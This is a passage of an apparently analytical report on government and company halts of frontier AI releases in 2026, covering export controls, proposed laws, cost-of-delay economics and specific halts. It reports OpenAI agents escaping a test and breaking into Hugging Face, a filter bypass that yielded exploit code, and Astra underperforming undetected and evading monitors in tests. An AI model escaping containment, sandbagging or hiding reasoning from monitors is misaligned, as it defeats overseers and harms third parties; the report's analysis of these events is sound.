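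On 29 September six companies signed a further voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

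Signing may still have some legal effect, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promised independent audits and then skipped them might face a deception case. But the case would take months or years, and it would punish the company for breaking its promise rather than block the model's release.

State laws on advanced AI don't fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, and notify the state of serious incidents, but it doesn't let officials block a model's release. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating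 changes that removed the prohibition.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, his commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two new models.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block help with cyberattacks, and gave selected organisations Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, for defensive work. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from the secretary, Howard Lutnick.

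The letter required a licence before any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models to a foreign person, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter didn't order Anthropic to take either model off the market, and US citizens and lawful permanent residents could have gone on using both because they don't count as foreign persons. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

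The government had learned of a report in which Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's filters. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In his letter, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

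The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions stayed in place for everyone else and for Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it had become unavailable.

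In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

It isn't clear that the finding justified the response. Anthropic reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders could not repeat the comparison from its account, which named the models but omitted the prompts and code. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the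 department's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He attributed that work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing institute, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, researchers at the same institute had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Whether the letter was lawful

The Commerce Department regularly uses private letters of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to named customers in China. No such letter had previously covered every foreign national in the world.

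The letter relied on two provisions. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second covers exports that might help military intelligence services in specified countries, including China and Russia, so it fits poorly with a ban that also applied to a nurse in Canada.

It is less clear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. The user sends a message and receives an answer, but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown pointed to three published opinions that industry relied on. A bill already before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked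 that authority.

Commerce could answer that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, which Anthropic itself has warned about. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the closest comparison, finished software, doesn't help the government. The rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can sometimes work back from the program to its source code. The essay calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

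Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any reported ruling. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a later challenger would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable.

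Even if the courts upheld this power, it would apply to few of the risks that ethical reviews find. A company able to verify nationality could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. The power requires a threat to national security, so it could not stop the companion chatbot or a face recognition system that misidentifies shoppers. Export rules also largely exempt published technology, which makes the power weakest against models that anyone can download.

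### A request with a threat behind it

The letter changed how developers had to interpret later requests. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed but said that a staggered release was not its preferred method. It also said that the flagship version, Sol, had not reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Fortune (2026).

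The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who described the government's decision as a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

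That was formally correct. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary path. A company is not entirely free to refuse a request if it expects a licence demand to follow.

The order's text allows both positions. Its disclaimer covers only what "this section" authorises. A later clause preserves any authority that other laws give to federal departments, and Commerce relied on one of those laws against Anthropic. So the order neither created nor removed any power to block a launch.

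This kind of pressure can work quickly, and it may have allowed time for useful tests of GPT-5.6, but it leaves very little for outsiders to examine. The government did not have to publish a finding, OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal, and nobody can say what result would have delayed the model's public release by another month.

### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to put such a power into law. The most influential group consists of Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, first reported the terms under discussion. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers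 were taking reasonable steps.

The Senate AI bill would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how far the power would go and disagreed about who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

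The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could give federal officials power over catastrophic risks but end the New York attorney general's power to stop a chatbot that harms teenagers. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would not have covered the cyber capabilities that worried Commerce in June, or the unrequested attacks that UK testers saw in GPT-6 Astra.

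Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a "kill switch" bill on 23 July that would require developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. A week before the bill was introduced, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had disclosed an attack by an AI agent. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, that had broken out of a test.

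A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day. If most of that came from one model, the company could pay the larger fine and still make money by leaving the model on. Criminal liability for executives, or a fine that doubled each day, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

The table sets these proposals beside two powers already in force and a plan from Anthropic.

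| Power or proposal | Who could stop a model | On what finding | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter (used in June 2026) | Commerce secretary, for foreign users only | A national security risk, without a published explanation | Negotiate, or sue on narrow grounds |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | That a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Offer commitments, or go to the EU's courts |
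| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Federal government | That the model is unsafe | Challenge the decision in federal court |
| "Kill switch" bill | Department of Homeland Security | An emergency, such as loss of control | Comply, or pay up to $20 million a day |
| Anthropic's plan | Federal government, after a test by a third party | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Rely on protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |

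A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner provides for 45 days of access to models, compared with up to 30 in the June order. More time would help evaluators, who have sometimes had only three days. But access alone doesn't let officials delay a launch if they find a problem.

In mid-September, Roll Call described consensus in Congress as elusive, with Trump still opposed to regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold reported that the negotiators might not even introduce a bill before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, and Anthropic paused new general releases on 30 November. Both companies announced the halts as their own decisions.

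### Whether the state should have a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an advanced AI model after outside testing. He compares these models with aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. The tests would be mandatory for models above a certain amount of computing power and would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their tests, because nobody yet knew which risks to regulate, but he now thinks the dangers are clear enough.

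Giving a regulator the power to stop launches would also address the reason Anthropic gave for no longer promising to pause alone, because a regulator can hold a careful company and its less careful rivals to the same standard. It can do this only within its jurisdiction. An American rule could keep a Chinese model out of American data centres but could not stop its development.

Amodei has a commercial interest here. Anthropic can afford months of outside testing more easily than a new competitor, and it already has much of the staff and paperwork that a regulator would want. His computing-power threshold would exempt most small developers at first. But as training costs fall, a fixed threshold will either cover many more companies or need constant revision.

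The White House prefers to let companies decide. In the June order, Trump wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The argument for this is serious, and Amodei acknowledges part of it. Regulators often know too little about a new technology to judge it well, so their rules can impose heavy burdens while missing the real danger. A mistaken block may also deprive people of something useful. Defenders of computer networks lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a weakness that, if Anthropic's tests are right, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

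However, self-regulation has to work when a company is under pressure to launch, and companies have reserved wide discretion for that situation. OpenAI's managers knew of the UK findings on Astra and could weigh them as they liked. Leaving the decision to companies makes sense only if their judgment is better than a regulator's even when waiting would lose them money.

Critics also worry about giving one official so much authority. An official who can block a model could use that power to reward friends, punish opponents, or demand changes unrelated to safety. The June letter raised this concern in practice. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out. No public evidence shows that they did,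 but the letter's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel. Kessler confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter without the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application would receive.

Yet Lutnick took Fable 5 offline for 19 days without any new statute. Congress can't avoid concentrated authority by doing nothing if officials already exercise it through export rules and private requests. If the courts decided that using a model is not an export, the objection to a new law would become stronger, because the law would then give the government a power it didn't have. Until then, a narrow statute might leave officials with less discretion than they have now, provided it also barred them from using export letters for the same purpose.

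Anthropic takes a similar position. In a statement on the night of the letter, it supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could require the official to publish a finding, with dangerous details removed, and could make the order lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have acted within hours, and his restrictions would have ended before the 30-day limit, but Anthropic would have known on the first evening what it had to fix.

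## Working out what a delay costs and who pays it

When no regulator orders a halt, executives compare what a delay would cost the company with what it would save. The saving depends on how likely the harm is, how much the delay would reduce it, and how much of the damage the company would pay for.

### What goes into the cost of delay

The most visible cost of a delay is the extra profit the company would have earned by launching on time. This is less than the new product's full profit for that period, because the company can go on selling its older product and some buyers will wait for the new one. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

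Computing contracts can make a week of delay cost a company far more than the profit it would have earned that week. Suppose an AI service would bring in $100 million a week. The company would spend $70 million on rented servers and $10 million on costs that arise only when people use the service, leaving a profit of $20 million. If it must pay for the servers whether or not it launches, each week of delay costs it $90 million. If it can put the idle servers to other work worth $40 million a week, the cost falls to $50 million.

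Money spent on training the model is gone whether the company launches or halts, so it should affect the decision only if halting makes the model worthless. Jackson reported that OpenAI would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled one, so much of that training may still be useful. Even so, executives may find a large training bill hard to ignore, especially if they approved it.

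Outsiders can look for computing commitments in a company's prospectus or annual report, because US rules require listed companies to describe their material cash needs, including those from long-term contracts. They can then compare the payments due over the next year with the cash the company holds. A company with plenty of cash can leave servers idle for months, but one that relies on each quarter's sales may have to borrow or cut staff.

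The cost of permanently losing customers is the easiest to exaggerate, because nobody can check the forecast until long after the decision, but it is real. A business that has rewritten its software to work with a rival's model may not switch back. A delayed model also faces cheaper competition at launch. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a rival could match a model for about a fifth less than its original cost after eight weeks, and for half the original cost after six months.

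If the invented service launches eight weeks late, at $50 million a week, the company loses $400 million during the delay. If it also loses $350 million in future profit from customers who never come back, its cost of delay is $750 million.

### Who pays for the delay

| Cost | Who pays | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the delay | Shareholders, including staff paid in shares | An older product that still sells |
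| Customers who do not return | Shareholders, including staff paid in shares | Contracts that run past the delay |
| Idle computing | Shareholders, and lenders if the company runs out of cash | Other work for the servers |
| Plans that depended on the launch | Business customers | Early warning, or a substitute product |
| Benefits that arrive late | People who would have used the product | A limited release to those who need it most |

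Paying staff in shares gives reviewers a personal stake in the launch. A reviewer with $500,000 in company stock loses $25,000 if a hold lowers the share price by 5%. Executives typically own much more. The shares would also fall after a scandal, but the reviewer may expect to have sold them by then.

People who would have benefited from a delayed product often don't know it exists, so they can't complain about the delay as business customers can. If a hypothetical diagnostic tool would prevent five deaths a week, an eight-week delay would mean 40 preventable deaths, which a review body will miss if it considers only the tool's errors. The benefit lost by delaying a companion chatbot is probably much smaller, though some lonely teenagers might have valued the chatbot.

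### When halting pays for the company

A company that counts only its own money will halt a launch if

p × L × r × s > C

Here p is the chance that the product causes a particular harm, L is the size of that harm in dollars, and C is the cost of delay. r is the fraction of the risk that the delay would remove, which is 1 if engineers can repair the fault completely and 0 if they would release the same product eight weeks later. The borne share of harm, s, is the fraction of the damage that the maker pays for.

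In the invented example, the service has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The company would pay for 10% of that damage, and the delay would cost it $750 million.

| | Delay removes all the risk (r = 1) | Delay removes half the risk (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Company's saving if it pays for 10% of the harm | $200 million | $100 million |
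| Company's cost of delay | $750 million | $750 million |
| What the company does | Launches | Launches |
| Borne share above which it would halt | 37.5% | 75% |

If a delay allowed a complete repair, it would cost the company $750 million and save it $200 million, so the company launches, even though the delay would prevent an expected $2 billion in total harm. No one at the company has to be reckless or dishonest to reach this decision, because a correct calculation of the company's own costs and savings favors launching.

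A company also can't pay out more than it has. If this one were worth $30 billion and had no insurance, it could cover at most 30% of a $100 billion disaster before going bankrupt. However strict the courts were, its share would stay below the 37.5% at which halting saves it money.

The result is very sensitive to p, the chance of harm, which is usually the least certain number. With the other figures unchanged and a complete repair available, the company would halt if it put p above 7.5%. If reviewers say only that they suspect p is between 1% and 10%, the head of product can choose a figure that supports the decision they prefer. The formula also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a smaller loss that is certain, which understates the case for waiting if the harm could kill many people or be irreversible.

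### What society loses

Part of the company's $750 million loss is what economists call a transfer. When a customer buys from a rival during the delay, the rival's shareholders gain much of what the company's shareholders lose. Suppose rivals gain $450 million, so the companies together lose $300 million, and users who wait or settle for a worse product lose benefits worth $500 million. The delay then costs society $800 million.

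That is well below the $2 billion in harm that a complete repair would avoid, and slightly below the $1 billion that half a repair would avoid. But if the delay removed only 30% of the risk, it would avoid $600 million in harm, and society would be better off launching without the delay. Reviewers who want a halt therefore need some idea of what the engineers will do during the delay.

A delay reduces risk less if customers switch to a rival whose product has the same fault. If half of the users switch, the delay removes only about half of the risk, even if the repair is perfect. This is the best argument for the competitor clauses in safety frameworks, but it doesn't apply to a model that might escape during its developer's own tests, because that model could harm people even if nobody buys it.

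### When a rival will not wait

Besides gaining the customers who leave, the rival may respond by cutting its safety work, and the first company may cut its own in anticipation. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows the team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. A team receives 1 if it wins with a safe AI, and everyone receives 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0, if it is equally happy to see the rival win, to 1, if it finds the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

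Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can overtake it by setting its own just below 0.4. Overtaking gives that team an expected payoff of almost 0.4, while letting the leader win gives it 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it overtakes. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.4. The other team would then have to go down to 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing, so the leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

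The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, halving the lead raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, while reducing the enmity to 0.2 removes the danger. In the paper's model, extra teams can also make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Most surprisingly, the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners.

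In this model, a disaster hurts the team that causes it as much as it hurts anyone else, yet the teams still race. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to stop such a race.

The model assumes a single prize, one choice of safety level per team, and no regulator or agreement that could restrain the teams. Chatbot companies face weaker pressure, because the one in second place still has customers and can release a better model a few months later. The assumptions fit automated AI research better, because an early lead there might keep growing. Anthropic's current promise to delay such research while it is clearly ahead follows the model's logic, in which only a team with a comfortable lead can be careful and still expect to win.

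Real companies can also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. Sam Altman and other AI leaders quickly backed Amodei's call on 12 September 2026 for slower development, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow down. He noted that the companies had not announced a moratorium on training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use any pause to catch up.

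### What earlier delays cost

Just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic decided to hold back its first Claude model. The delay lasted roughly six months. Amodei told the CFR audience that the company had been unsure how safe the model was and had not wanted to start a race. He said Anthropic had arguably given up the chance "to seize the ChatGPT moment" and that the delay had "real commercial consequences".

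Amodei gave no figure for the loss, and he had little reason to play it down because he told the story as evidence of his company's good character. Nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT. Anthropic survived the loss and sold shares to the public four years later. Amodei also thought the decision had set the company's culture, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

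The delay did not prevent a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began without Anthropic. In the formula, r was close to 0 for that danger, though the six months may have removed more of the risk that Claude itself posed.

Jackson reported that OpenAI's customers reacted to the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra by promising to move to Anthropic's models. The cancellation was also awkward for the company because it came just before DevDay, its annual event for software developers. Angry posts are weak evidence of lost revenue because threatening to leave is easy, but a business that has built its software around OpenAI's models may need weeks of work to switch. Cancelled subscriptions and unrenewed contracts over the following months would be a much better measure.

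### What share prices can show

Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to hurt the companies that supply AI developers more than the large technology companies that run data centres. On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's call, an index of US-listed chipmakers fell almost 6%. *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元* (樊, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave a preliminary estimate that chip and AI hardware companies worldwide had lost more than $500 billion in market value. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 11% in Tokyo.

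Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2% that morning. Luria said this was because they could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. If he is right, part of what chipmakers' shareholders lost went to their customers' shareholders, and a general slowdown would cost the industry much less than $500 billion.

Investors that day were reacting to talk of slower development, and no company had halted a launch. They also had other bad news to consider, which Roytburg listed as oil above $108 a barrel, a 5% yield on ten-year US government bonds, and fears of another interest rate rise. 樊 also quoted analysts who doubted that AI spending would fall, partly because companies will need chips to run their existing models even if they train new ones less often.

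On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If the delay caused that rise, shareholders gained from it, and the company would have benefited from halting even if it expected to pay for none of the harm.

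One morning's share price can't establish that. A change in price reflects everything investors have learned since the last trade, and over that weekend they had also heard rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. On the same morning, Amodei published proposals for regulating the whole industry, which might help a company that already meets them. Anthropic's shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, and new shares often move sharply. If Anthropic's typically moved 4% a day, a 7% rise would be unusual but not extraordinary.

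Investors may also have been relieved that the delay was short, or have concluded that a model worth delaying must be very capable. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra to make the model seem very capable, though he thought many people in AI sincerely feared the dangers. Delaying training also does less immediate damage to sales than holding back a finished product.

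A better test would compare the company's shares with those of similar companies over several days and repeat the comparison for many halts, but there have been too few halts to do this. Even a perfect measurement would show only how investors thought the delay would affect shareholders' future profits. It would leave out the effect on the people the delay protected, except to the extent that investors expected the company to compensate them.

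### How much of the harm companies expect to pay for

Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider the people their company affects, but the risk section of its prospectus is written for investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that the section covers the risks AI could pose to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the risks Anthropic's products could pose to everyone else. In the formula's terms, the section deals with harm only after multiplying it by s. Chakravorti proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering the omitted risks.

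The prospectus does suggest that s would be low in the worst cases. Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Once a company had used up its insurance and its own assets, the victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining losses.

Anthropic also tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A written warning from ethical reviewers can be used the same way. It makes it easier for an injured person to prove that the company knew of the danger, which increases the share of the harm that the company bears. This gives executives a reason to heed reviewers' warnings, but also a reason to discourage reviewers from writing them down.

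### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. According to the state, they ran on experimental models from which OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed the protections it builds into public releases. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging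 Face told it. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

This attack happened during OpenAI's own tests, so delaying a public release would not have prevented it. OpenAI would have had to stop the tests when the first agents got out. That would probably have been far cheaper than holding back a finished product, since the company would have lost research time but no sales. If the state's account is right, OpenAI's failure to stop led to an investigation, a lawsuit and damage to its reputation, while Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in.

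Part of the damage falls on people no agent attacked. According to the complaint, businesses, governments and ordinary internet users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A hospital that buys stronger network security because of such attacks can't easily recover the money from OpenAI, so this spending adds to the harm but adds little to what the company pays.

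Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties, and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the penalties would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted only 80 losses of control, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

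Making a company surrender profits, unlike making it pay for damage, reduces what it gains by refusing to wait. The company in the invented example gains $750 million by launching on time. If it saw a 75% chance that a court would take that money away, its expected gain would fall to $187.5 million, less than the $200 million it expects to save by halting. It would then halt, even though it still expected to pay for only 10% of the harm. The court wouldn't have to put a value on the harm, but it would have to work out which profits came from launching too early.

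### Meta's settlement

In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims that it had designed Instagram with addictive features, knowingly exposed young users to serious mental harm, and misled the public about safety. This is the largest recent example of a technology company paying for harm to its users, though it doesn't concern an AI product. Boyce (2026), in *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms*, reported that the settlement involved 47 states and over $17 billion. The agreement still needed a court's approval.

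*Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay "up to" $17.1 billion over the next decade, and calculates that this was 1.17% of Meta's market value. The full amount equals about 31 days of sales, based on the 2025 revenue of $201 billion given in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). If Meta paid in ten equal yearly instalments, the total would be worth about $11.5 billion today at an 8% interest rate.

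In addition to the money, Meta agreed to limit children to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., and stop notifications during school hours. Children who spend less time on the apps see fewer advertisements, so these changes may cost Meta revenue for years.

Even so, the settlement doesn't show what share of the harm Meta is paying for, because nobody has established how much harm the company did. If the harm totaled $171 billion, Meta would be paying for a tenth of it, and if it totaled $34.2 billion, for half. The states began investigating in 2021 and many of them sued in 2023, so some of the people who approved the features had years to sell their shares or change jobs before the settlement.

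Large settlements can still change later decisions at other companies. According to Hong, the largest comparable settlement of the previous four years was the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024 over its use of biometric data. If a delay would cost a company $750 million, the company would delay to avoid a $1.4 billion settlement only if doing so reduced the chance of one by more than 53 percentage points. For a $17.1 billion settlement, a reduction of 4.4 percentage points would be enough, without discounting for the years before payment.

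## Carrying out a halt and deciding when to end it

Whoever orders a halt must also decide what stops, which records staff must keep, whom the company tells, what would justify restarting and who can approve the restart. Anthropic and OpenAI faced these questions in four halts between April and November 2026. Both companies explained some of what they did, but it is not public whether a board committee ordered any of the halts.

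### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its researchers had found unusually good at discovering and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to selected organisations, mainly technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said that it chose this restriction and that its safety framework did not require it.

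The restriction stopped only the general release. The selected organisations and Anthropic's staff could use the model straight away. The restriction ended about two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released the filtered Claude Fable 5 to the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

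Fable 5 still had the dangerous ability, but filters restricted its use. Filtering an ability instead of removing it can be a sound way to end a halt over misuse, because defenders need the same ability that attackers want. But the public then depends on the filters, and Amazon's researchers had got around Fable 5's by the end of launch week.

Anthropic has not disclosed whether its board or its management chose the restriction, or what standard the filters had to meet before the restriction could end.

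### OpenAI slows work on Astra

OpenAI's slowdown began after its agents, which ran on other models, broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role.

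Astra took no part in that attack. OpenAI's evaluators raised a separate concern about the model, and on 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capability. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. A "significant number" of jobs involving Astra or other cyber models were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Other Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and continued. OpenAI also ran smaller training experiments to see how the models behaved before attempting the large run.

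The date full training resumed is uncertain. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, gives 28 August as the end of a two-week pause. But OpenAI was already describing the pause in the past tense ten days earlier, so the date may apply only to the largest run.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the approach to Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

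By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the "Critical" level. The company therefore ended the halt because it judged its new safeguards good enough, not because the original worry had proved false. The safeguards OpenAI listed were stronger isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model did internally, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. OpenAI also monitored Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers had it use tools.

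The evidence was mixed on whether this was enough. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes get past them during sabotage tasks. Transformer, a publication about AI, said researchers "can't understand or confidently control" Astra's cyber capabilities.

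OpenAI pointed out that testers had ordered the evasion, which is a fair reason not to assume the model would ordinarily behave this way. But reading the model's reasoning was central to the new monitoring, and OpenAI had found that Astra made this harder. The case for release therefore depended more on safeguards that work whatever the model writes, such as isolation from the internet.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

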